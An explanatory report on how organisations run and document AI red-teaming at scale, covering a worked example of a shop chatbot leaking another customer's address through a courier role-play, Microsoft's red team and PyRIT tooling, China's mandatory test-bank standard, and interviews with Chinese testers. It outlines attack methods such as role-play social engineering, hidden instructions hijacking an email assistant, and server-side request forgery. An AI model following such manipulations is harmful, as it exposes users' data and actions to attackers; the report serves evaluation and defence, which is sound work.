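# Organisational capacity to run and report AI red-teaming at scale

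## What running and reporting AI red-teaming involves

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs attack an AI system to find harmful or insecure behaviour. Companies that train large language models do it, as do government institutes, outside specialists and companies that build products on those models. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, and adds that testers often work with the developer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the term more narrowly in *AI Red Teaming*, describing it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude in-house teams.

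The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. Commercial security firms took up the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

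Red-teaming is one kind of model evaluation, which means any systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. Another common kind is the automated benchmark, in which a program gives a model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, benchmarks can be used to rank models because every model gets the same prompts. A red team writes prompts for one system and changes them as it learns, so its results are hard to compare with those of other teams. Red-teaming can also be automated. Of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 190 relied on automated attackers. Red teams may also test the whole product, including its filters and databases, which is how Microsoft's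 team describes its aim in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

An auditor is an outside party that checks an organisation's claims, records and processes against a standard, while a red team looks for any way to make the system fail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey, cites a warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one makes people share less about their weak points. However, *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. An auditor can still use a red team's records if the team kept them.

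### One round of work

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service bot built on an outside supplier's language model and connected to a tool that looks up orders. A tester, logged in as one customer, gets the bot to reveal another customer's name and address.

Before that can happen, the shop's product owner and the head of the red team choose a threat. They decide who the attacker is (an ordinary customer with a login), what counts as success (any personal detail from another account) and what is off limits. Security teams call the resulting document the rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI red teams adopt such rules, with the host setting the scope and legally protecting good-faith testers, and the testers staying within bounds.

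The instructions to testers belong in the file too, because they affect the results. In simulations, Feffer and colleagues gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't, though that comparison rests on only five source templates and may reflect other differences between them.

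Engineers then arrange access. Testers usually get the interface that customers use, sometimes a version without safeguards, and occasionally the model's internal parameters. The shop sets up a copy of the bot with made-up customer data, so that a successful attack doesn't expose anyone's real address. The record for this step lists the accounts, their permissions and the exact configuration under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, does not cover red-teaming, but its advice on records also applies here. It recommends recording both the model and its host, because the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

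The testers who carry out the attack may be subject experts, security engineers, crowdworkers or another language model. At the shop, a tester asks outright for a stranger's order and the bot refuses. She then poses as a courier with a torn label and asks it to confirm the name and address for an order number one digit away from her own. The bot complies. She repeats the conversation 50 times, because language models' answers vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, and the attack works seven times. The log holds all 50 conversations, including the 43 failures.

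Teams have to judge each output. For the shop, a short script can check whether the address belongs to the logged-in customer. Hate speech and medical advice are harder to judge, so teams use human reviewers, classifiers or a second language model. They usually report an attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, which in the shop example is 7/50, or 14%. Judges make mistakes. One developer told Ofcom that its classifier had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content, and another interviewee put the "saturation point" for human reviewers at about 20 hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated judges against human labels on a sample and keeping the judges' logs.

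The red team next proposes a severity rating, which the manager responsible for the risk accepts or disputes in writing. The testing platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) grades findings from Critical to Info, based on the type of harm and how fully the target complied. Likelihood also matters. The shop's leak takes one login and a short conversation, so it rates High. A flaw that appears only after twenty turns of conversation would probably rate lower, and an expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on such flaws.

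The product engineers fix the problem and record the change in a ticket with a name and a date. They could filter out the courier story, but that would block little besides that wording. Sinha and colleagues point out that many weaknesses in AI models have no known patch, and recommend designs that do not depend on the model being secure. For the shop, that means changing the lookup tool to reject any order outside the logged-in account, even if the model requests it.

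The red team then retests with the original attack and variants of it, and logs the results against the new version. If the attempts are independent, zero failures in fifty is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Getting that upper bound under 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests periodic rounds of testing to catch updates that open new exploits or weaken safeguards that used to work.

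All of this goes into the finding, a record of a failure with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The fields below combine the evidence that *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists for each finding, the run settings from the international guidance, and the questions about follow-up that Feffer and colleagues put to red teams in 2024.

| Field | Entry for the invented finding |
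|---|---|
| Identity | Finding number, date, tester |
| System | Bot build 4.2, model name and version, host, code version |
| Settings | System instructions, randomness setting, tools connected, safeguards on |
| Threat and instructions | Customer with ordinary login; link to rules of engagement |
| Input | Full conversation, including the courier role play |
| Output | Name and address of a dummy customer |
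| Attempts | 7 successes in 50 |
| Judging | Script compares address with account; a person checked all 7 |
| Severity | High, with reasons and the name of the manager who agreed |
| Category | Tags from public catalogues of AI and software weaknesses |
| Fix | Ownership check in the lookup tool; engineer and date |
| Retest | 0 successes in 300 on build 4.3 |
| Disclosure | Who received the finding, when, and what the team withheld |

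Reporting comes last. The head of the red team writes for several readers: engineers need the exact prompt, senior managers need the severity and the state of the fix, and the public may get a summary without the working attack. The team should also tell the model's supplier, since other customers may have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which a warning did not spread widely enough. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

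### What scale adds

Ofcom estimated the staff time needed for a hypothetical exercise in which a social media service uses 10,000 prompts to test one chatbot for one harm, eating-disorder content. The total was 143 person-days: 43 for planning, 55 for running the attacks, and 45 for analysis and report-writing. This total does not include computing costs or fixes.

If a company had twenty such products, each with four releases a year, and repeated the whole exercise for every release, it would need 11,440 person-days a year, or roughly fifty full-time staff, to test for a single harm. No company would do it exactly this way, and Ofcom expects repeat exercises to be cheaper. But the amount of work involved helps explain why organisations build evaluation pipelines, the software and steps that run tests, score outputs, store logs and produce results.

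A pipeline makes attacks easy to generate, which leaves more results to review and act on. Feffer and colleagues ended their 2026 experiment with 20,812 usable pairs of attack and response, too many to review by hand, so they used a language model to judge them. A company in that position needs people to check the model's judgments, separate real faults from false alarms and follow up with engineers on fixes. It also needs to track which results are out of date, because a test of March's build is weak evidence about June's.

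The shop might also have to report a real leak to a data-protection regulator, its insurer and a corporate client's auditor. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also give the European AI Office a safety and security document called a Model Report. These reports may have different deadlines, counted from the discovery of a leak, a model's release or the end of the financial year. A team that recorded the finding properly can draw every report from that record instead of having to reconstruct the finding, perhaps after the affected build is no longer available.

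### Three strengths of evidence

If the shop tells a client that it red-teams its bot before every release, the claim may be true, but the client has no way to know. An organisation's word about itself is the weakest evidence. When an organisation says it could meet a requirement or pass an audit, the claim is called self-assessed readiness.

Documents are better because an auditor can check whether the rules of engagement predate the test, whether the logs match the findings, and whether the company retested each fix and ran a round of red-teaming for each release. But a company can write documents afterwards or show only the flattering ones. Two proposals try to prevent this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes reporting commitments made before a test begins and a log of the test as it ran. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers report failures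 and null results alongside successes and, for some claims, keep tamper-evident records.

The strongest result is one that an outsider can reproduce. An external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests the system itself, takes build 4.2 with the recorded settings and repeats the courier conversation. The bot's wording will differ from run to run, but the success rate should roughly match. This only works if the shop kept the old build and noted its settings. Companies also have a fair reason not to publish attacks that work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* allows for that if they list what they withhold, justify it, offer a way to get access and state when they will reconsider.

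Compliance counts as demonstrated when an outsider confirms it through records, tests or inspection, so either good documents or a reproduced result can support it. Neither can show that a system has no other faults. Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it was not designed to test for.

### The charge that red-teaming is for show

Feffer and colleagues published the best-known criticism of red-teaming in early 2024, after reviewing 104 research papers and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should do it or what to report. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. All six exposed problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. They wrote that using red-teaming to answer every safety concern verges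 on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

This evidence came from public documents, and the survey acknowledges that companies may do more in private. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Testing can also lead companies to limit a release. Ofcom cites OpenAI's decision to limit the release of Voice Engine, a synthetic speech tool, after small-scale tests. The criticism is strongest on reporting, because it was often impossible to tell from what the companies published whether they had fixed the faults they found.

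Majumdar and colleagues also argue that red-teaming is "performative" unless the organisation tracks its findings, ranks them, fixes them and checks the fixes. They think red teams spend too much effort on models and too little on the products and institutions around them. This focus misses faults like the shop's leak, which the lookup tool caused as much as the model did.

The proposed remedies differ in how much work they require. Feffer and colleagues offered a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They also said that any report should state what resources were used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the system has had. A team with decent records could supply all of that in an afternoon. Majumdar and colleagues make six recommendations. Red teams should study whole systems, work alongside ordinary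 software testing, model threats that arise when components interact, and exchange findings with the people who manage deployment. Organisations should keep watching for changes in behaviour after release. The sixth recommendation is a shared disclosure system with standard flaw reports and legal protection for good-faith testers, which no company can build alone.

Some developers told Ofcom that a prescriptive red-teaming standard could lock in a single approach while the field is young. Participants at a 2023 workshop thought any legal mandate should concern risk management as a whole, with red-teaming as one tool within it (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*).

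Work on standards has started. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned international specification for red-teaming, became a registered project in April 2025. Singapore has proposed a companion standard on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists it as a working-group draft. Guidance on fixed tests is slightly further along. In January 2026 NIST invited comments on a full draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

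## Microsoft: one red team for more than a hundred AI products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, seven years before ISO/IEC registered its project on red-teaming, so the team had to work out its own methods. The team is a central group of specialists, separate from the product engineers, that tests AI systems from across the company.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team, initially with cybersecurity experts who looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that would fool the machine-learning models of the time. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led Microsoft researchers studying whether generative AI could harm people, including through faults that nobody had set out to exploit. According to Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 feature for the company's news site, the groups began working together and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a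 national security specialist.

### From eight operations a year to a hundred

The team's January 2025 paper covers more than 80 operations (planned rounds of testing) on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* dates the start of this work to 2021 and breaks the products down as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants).

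Models on their own made up about a quarter of the list, which is a fair answer to Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that models get too much attention. But a count of products doesn't show how much time the team spent on each, and one large new model may take longer to test than ten plugins.

The figures cover operations up to October 2024. Eighty operations in three years and ten months is about 21 a year, but that average is misleading, because Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts 67 in 2024 alone. If the team spread those evenly over the year, it had done about 56 by the end of October, which leaves roughly 24 for the previous three years, or eight a year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 in 2025. So the team went from one operation every six or seven weeks to about two a week in 2025.

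The paper doesn't give the number of testers or the hours per operation, so it is hard to estimate how many staff this workload requires. If each operation took 143 person-days, as in Ofcom's hypothetical exercise, 100 operations a year would take 14,300 person-days, or more than sixty full-time staff. If a typical operation took two testers two weeks, nine people could do all 100.

### A common form for very different tests

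A team that tests image generators, email assistants and speech models needs one way to record its findings. Microsoft's team uses a five-part scheme, which it calls an ontology. Its paper applies the scheme to five case studies, including one on an AI application that processes video.

| Part of the scheme | The video case, in general terms |
|---|---|
| System: what the team tested | An application that processes video files from users |
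| Actor: who causes the harm | An attacker who can upload a file |
| Tactics and techniques: the attacker's aims at each stage, and the methods | Find out what software the service runs, then upload a file that makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf |
| Weakness: the fault that lets it work | An out-of-date copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, with a well-known flaw called server-side request forgery |
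| Impact: what follows | The attacker could reach internal resources and gain higher privileges |

The product team replaced the old component and isolated it from the network. The flaw had little to do with AI, and testers who only typed prompts into the application would probably have missed it. A red team for AI products therefore needs people who can do conventional security testing as well.

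The actor can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In another case study, the team tested how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, where the possible impact is psychological. Microsoft says in its summary of the paper that the scheme gives the team a single way to interpret and share security and safety findings.

The scheme is good for sorting findings, but these five parts alone aren't enough to reproduce one, because they leave out most of the fields in the online shop's record, from the build number to the retest. The team may well hold those details internally, but the published case studies don't name the products, so an outsider can't repeat the tests.

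### What the team automated

By the time the team wrote its paper, it had more products to test than people could cover by hand. It addressed this with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which it released as open-source software in February 2024. PyRIT can create prompts, run attacks and score the responses. It can also rewrite a prompt in many forms, use one language model to attack another over several turns, and repeat an attack to estimate how often it works.

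Microsoft reports that later versions of PyRIT gave the team a central place for prompts and datasets, so testers can reuse an attack from one operation in the next. In April 2025 the company connected PyRIT to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Customers can use the resulting AI Red Teaming Agent to simulate attacks and produce reports. Another tool, RAMPART, turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief.

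The team kept several kinds of work for people. In Microsoft's account, language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those subjects need experts. People also have to decide what counts as harmful in a given country, and whether a chatbot has answered a distressed user well. (The team's paper adds that managers must look after testers who see disturbing material.)

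Ray reports that in 2024 the red team's members spoke 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. When Microsoft tested Phi-3.5, one of its family of small language models, automated tests in several languages showed that safety training had made the model refuse harmful requests more often. Red-teamers noticed that it sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. A program that only counted refusals would have marked those replies as successes.

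### Why the team says red-teaming is not benchmarking

One of the paper's eight lessons is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that are already defined. The team argues that new abilities can bring harms that no benchmark covers, and that the same output may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. In one case study, the team combined a language model with speech software to test whether the resulting system could run an automated scam. Testers had to build that scenario before anyone could measure it. Red-teaming takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, so it makes sense to use it where benchmarks don't yet exist.

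Testers often don't need attacks computed from a model's internal parameters, because simple methods, such as rewording a request or putting text inside an image, may work just as well. This makes a central team more practical, since its members can test many products through the interfaces customers use.

Microsoft assigns finding faults and measuring them to different teams. Its red team passes the problems it finds to a measurement team, which works out how serious they are, and other groups then deal with them. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, calls the team an "indicator light". She says "the full workup" is the job of the people who run measurements, and the mechanic's role belongs to the product and platform engineers.

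The measurement team has its own evaluation pipeline. Microsoft describes a pipeline in which one language model plays a hostile user interacting with the system under test, and another labels the system's outputs according to rules written by experts. Staff compare these labels with human ones. The pipeline then calculates the share of harmful outputs.

This arrangement lets a small group of testers move on to the next product, but a finding can get lost at each handover. In The AI Summit's *From neuroscience to AI security*, Westerhoff says the testing happens before launch and before mitigation, so red-team results may come from a version quite different from the one customers get.

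Microsoft's Phi developers used a "break-fix" cycle. They prepared safety data, trained the model on it, ran evaluations, and sent the best candidates to the red team, then used its findings to prepare more data. Microsoft reports that after several rounds, Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content. Testers checked whether Phi-4 would guess personal traits from a speaker's voice. It did so for 27% of test prompts, and for 0.4% after the developers added an instruction not to.

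That result is more useful than most of what Microsoft publishes about red-teaming, because it gives a failure rate before and after a specific fix. It would be more useful if it included the number of prompts. The fix also depends on the instruction, which developers can leave out when they download Phi, an open model.

### Which products get the central team

In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team every generative application it rated high-risk. A year later, the company said its central team handled the highest-risk systems and models. In 2024 these included every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service and every Phi release. The 2026 report describes the team's work as covering "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios", which leaves a good deal to judgment.

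Most releases can't have had their own red-team operation. In 2024 product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert review before release, and the red team ran 67 operations, about one for every 19 cases. There were nearly 2,500 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 and about 100 operations in 2025, or roughly one operation for every 25 cases. These ratios are rough because the two later periods overlap by only six months, a case may be a small upgrade, and one operation can cover several products. But reviews seem to have grown faster than red-team operations.

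According to Microsoft, employees now answer a short set of factual questions about their product early in the process, and an automated system then sends them to the relevant requirements. A separate "Sensitive Uses" review covers systems that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. This review received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months.

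This is probably the only way to handle thousands of releases, but it depends heavily on accurate answers. If an engineer overlooks a feature that should raise the risk rating, the product may never reach the specialists. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process, and it would help to know how many ratings they changed.

Product teams have plenty to do whether or not the central team gets involved. They must:

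- assess the possible harms of the system, and carry out privacy and security reviews;
- test for the risks they identify, and measure whether their safeguards work;
- go through their approach with responsible-AI experts before release;
- write documentation for users;
- collect reports of problems after release and deal with them.

They also red-team their own systems, using tools and guidance from the central team. In 2024 the central team trained 1,500 security and AI professionals inside and outside the company.

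Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf, is an example of how Microsoft divides the work between teams. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the assistant. The product team then ran the custom evaluations and added safeguards, such as asking the user to approve sensitive actions. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

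Product teams can also find expertise that a central team couldn't keep on staff. For Copilot Health, a service that answers questions about users' health, more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries joined members of the public in judging the answers. The product team also ran its own red-teaming exercises.

A central team's members are independent of the people who want to launch a product, and they see the same weakness appear in different products. The drawback is that products have to wait to be tested. When the number of releases grows faster than the team, more of the testing falls to people who are checking their own work.

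### Buying and borrowing outside help

Microsoft also hires or collaborates with outside experts. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes joint work with the US government on adversarial testing methods, including shared datasets and workflows.

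In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many serious failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no internal team has all of it. The company gave money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part directly in red-team operations.

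The gifts are small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU's Alignment Research Group received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs got that much, the total was $450,000. One gift would pay about $175 a day for an exercise the size of Ofcom's.

Microsoft attached no deliverables to the money. That is good for the researchers' independence, but the company can't count on the labs to test anything, so extra testing capacity would have to come from the network of specialists. The announcement doesn't say how many people will join the network, what access they will have or whether they may publish what they find, so for now EXTRA is better evidence that expertise is short than that the shortage is being solved.

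### What an auditor would need

Almost all of this comes from Microsoft. Its employees wrote the paper and picked the case studies, and the company sells a platform that includes the team's tools. Microsoft also publishes some unflattering findings, which adds to its credibility. For instance, it reports that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics.

But the paper leaves out the figures that would show whether the team has enough capacity. It gives no headcount, cost or hours per operation. It doesn't say how many findings the team made, what share the product teams fixed, or how many failures turned up later in products the team had already tested. The later transparency reports count operations, but a count is little evidence of how thorough they were.

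The 2026 report includes one example of a missed failure. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Log, which customers rely on to see who did what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The report doesn't say whether the red team had tested Copilot's logging. One case proves little, since no red team catches everything, but comparing a full list of incidents with the team's earlier operations would show what kinds of failure it tends to miss.

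In early 2025 an outside body certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certification demonstrates compliance in how Microsoft manages these two products, but it doesn't show customers what the red team found in them.

To judge the red-teaming itself, an auditor would need the list of releases with their risk ratings, and the dates, staff hours and tested build for each operation. The auditor would also need every finding from a sample of operations, with its severity, fix and retest. Microsoft may already have much of this, since it has been building internal tools to track test results and incidents. Releases that never reached the central team might be the most revealing to sample. The auditor could have someone else rate their risk from the product teams' original answers.

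## China: required test banks and the people who do the testing

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public follow a national standard that sets minimum numbers of test questions, sample sizes and pass marks, whereas Microsoft decides for itself which products its specialists test and how many prompts they use.

The legal basis is a July 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and explicitly excludes technology with no public users (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* explains that in practice this includes all the usual chatbots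 and image generators.

The company then files the service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that only calls a model someone else has already filed registers with the local office instead, under a separate procedure. The online shop would probably register its customer-service bot this way if the bot's supplier had filed the model.

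Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. Companies therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Beijing's regulators have cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

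### What a company has to test

The numbers come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 released a preliminary draft in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. The document became the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the national standard.

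Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence or pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Another five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven involve harm to other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

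| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of every risk, in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300, judged by people | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300, judged by people | Refuses no more than 5% |
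| Training data | None | 4,000 items for each medium (text, images, audio, video) checked by people, and 10% of all data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

Companies must update the question banks at least once a month. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. The standard doesn't specify how many questions or keywords must change each time.

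The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) merges two tests. The 95% refusal rate applies to the bank of 500 questions, while the 2,000 questions are used to check whether the answers are safe.

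These numbers are also not all strict requirements. The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the national standard, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". In the 2024 version, the bank sizes were recommendations that didn't affect the overall verdict. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the standard as not legally binding, though it may become binding in practice because companies need to get through the filing procedure.

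### The work in one assessment

For one assessment, a company runs up to 2,600 prompts, in two samples of 1,000 and two of 300. People judge 1,600 of the answers. If each answer takes two minutes to read, compare with the written criteria and record, the judging takes about 53 hours. Checking 4,000 items of training text at a minute each adds 67 hours, for a total of 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour days for one person.

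Raising the time per answer to five minutes brings the total to 25 days. A service trained on images as well as text needs another 4,000 items checked. These figures exclude writing the questions, collecting the paperwork and fixing the model, but a small company can manage the judging.

If companies had tested each of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 once, at the required minimum, they would have judged about 213,000 answers by hand. At two minutes per answer, that would take nearly 900 person-days. Companies must also reassess a service after important updates, so a company that makes four such updates a year would judge 6,400 answers.

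The Chinese test spreads 2,000 questions over 31 risks, an average of about 65 each. Ofcom's hypothetical exercise tests one chatbot with 10,000 prompts about a single harm, so the Chinese test covers far more risks in much less depth.

Regulators may expect more than the written minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Judging one answer to each of 70,000 questions by hand, at two minutes each, would take 292 person-days. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of answers people had to judge, and it predates the national standard.

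The standard is much vaguer about staff than about test questions. It requires a company to have enough monitoring personnel for the scale of its service but gives no figure. The EU's staffing rules also leave the number to judgement.

### Who checks the results

A company can run the assessment itself or hire an agency. Under the TC260 rules of 2024, it had to record whether its service met each provision and attach evidence. If it did the work in-house, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report. This gave the regulator documents to check and people to hold responsible, but the company was still judging its own service.

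Officials also test the models. Euronews (2024), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the CAC was testing models from large companies and start-ups with questions on politics and Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk describes several rounds of direct testing by the authorities before they accept a filing. This makes a filing better evidence than a company's own report, because an outsider has tested the model. But the public can't see how well each model did, because the CAC's notice gives no scores.

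According to 9to5Mac, which cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, specialised agencies now help companies pass the exam, much as tutors prepare American students for the SAT.

### What a pass is worth

Fixed numbers make it easy to catch a company that hasn't done the work. An auditor can count the questions and check the score on a fresh sample of 1,000. A sample that size is informative, because a model that answers 88% of the bank safely has at most about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or more in a random draw.

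But the pass mark is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on promoting terrorism, so a model could fail all 50, pass everything else and score 97.5%. Privacy needs only 20 questions, about ten of which would appear in a random sample. Ten standard questions would be unlikely to uncover the online shop's leak, which appeared only when the tester posed as a courier. A separate pass mark for each risk would stop a model from passing overall when it fails on one risk, but measuring each risk reliably would take more questions.

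The company also writes the questions, and the rules for the 2,000-question bank don't specify how difficult they should be. The Standardization Administration of China suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. That is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require the final assessment to use different questions. If a company trains its model on the assessment questions, a high score may be poor evidence of how the model handles new ones. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

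The officials' own testing is the best protection, provided the company and its coaches haven't seen the questions. An assessor could get a similar benefit by holding back part of the bank and trying several rewordings of each question.

These tests cover some dangers only lightly. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but the list of 31 risks does not explicitly include any of these. The 2025 standard also requires companies to monitor inputs for attacks, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs and does not have to attack the system.

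Many products may never go through the procedure. By July 2026, regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Most of them can't have been filed or registered, because there were more than six times as many of them as there were filed and registered services combined three months later. Some may not have needed to file.

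### What testers told researchers

Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*. The first two interviews were pilots. Of the other 15 people, six worked at technology companies as red-teamers, engineers or managers, two worked at outside red-teaming firms, two worked on government projects, and five were university researchers.

More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and none had more than four years. Their average age was 26, and only two of the 17 were women. Twelve of the 15 tested text models, eight tested image models, and two each tested video and audio models.

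One company tester described a day that began with reading about new threats. He then planned tests with colleagues, set up the environment, simulated attacks, analysed the results and wrote a report with suggested fixes for other departments. Security teams traditionally separate attackers (the red team) from defenders (the blue team), but several interviewees did both jobs.

Other jobs were much narrower. At a social media company, four people checked an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts for banned keywords, each covering a separate part of the list. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. This is adversarial testing in a very limited sense, since the testers already know what they are looking for.

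Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the available ones. Interviewees called these tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. But one outsourced tester, who had trouble collecting enough convincing misinformation to attack a system with, used ChatGPT to write many versions of each item, and his team adopted the method.

The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited people through social networks and then through the first interviewees' contacts, which may have brought in people with similar experiences. The interviews took place before the national standard took effect, so they can't show how companies have responded to it. They are better evidence of how testing can go wrong inside an organisation.

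### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for when a red team finds a serious fault and the organisation refuses or delays the changes needed to fix it. One outsourced tester's team got into AI weather-forecasting software through a back door and paused the sensors linked to it. The team had also generated fake disaster stories. Managers at first thought these might work as social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not repair it.

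Late testing made such conflicts more likely. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it started just before release. By then a fundamental fault is expensive to fix. Another tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win.

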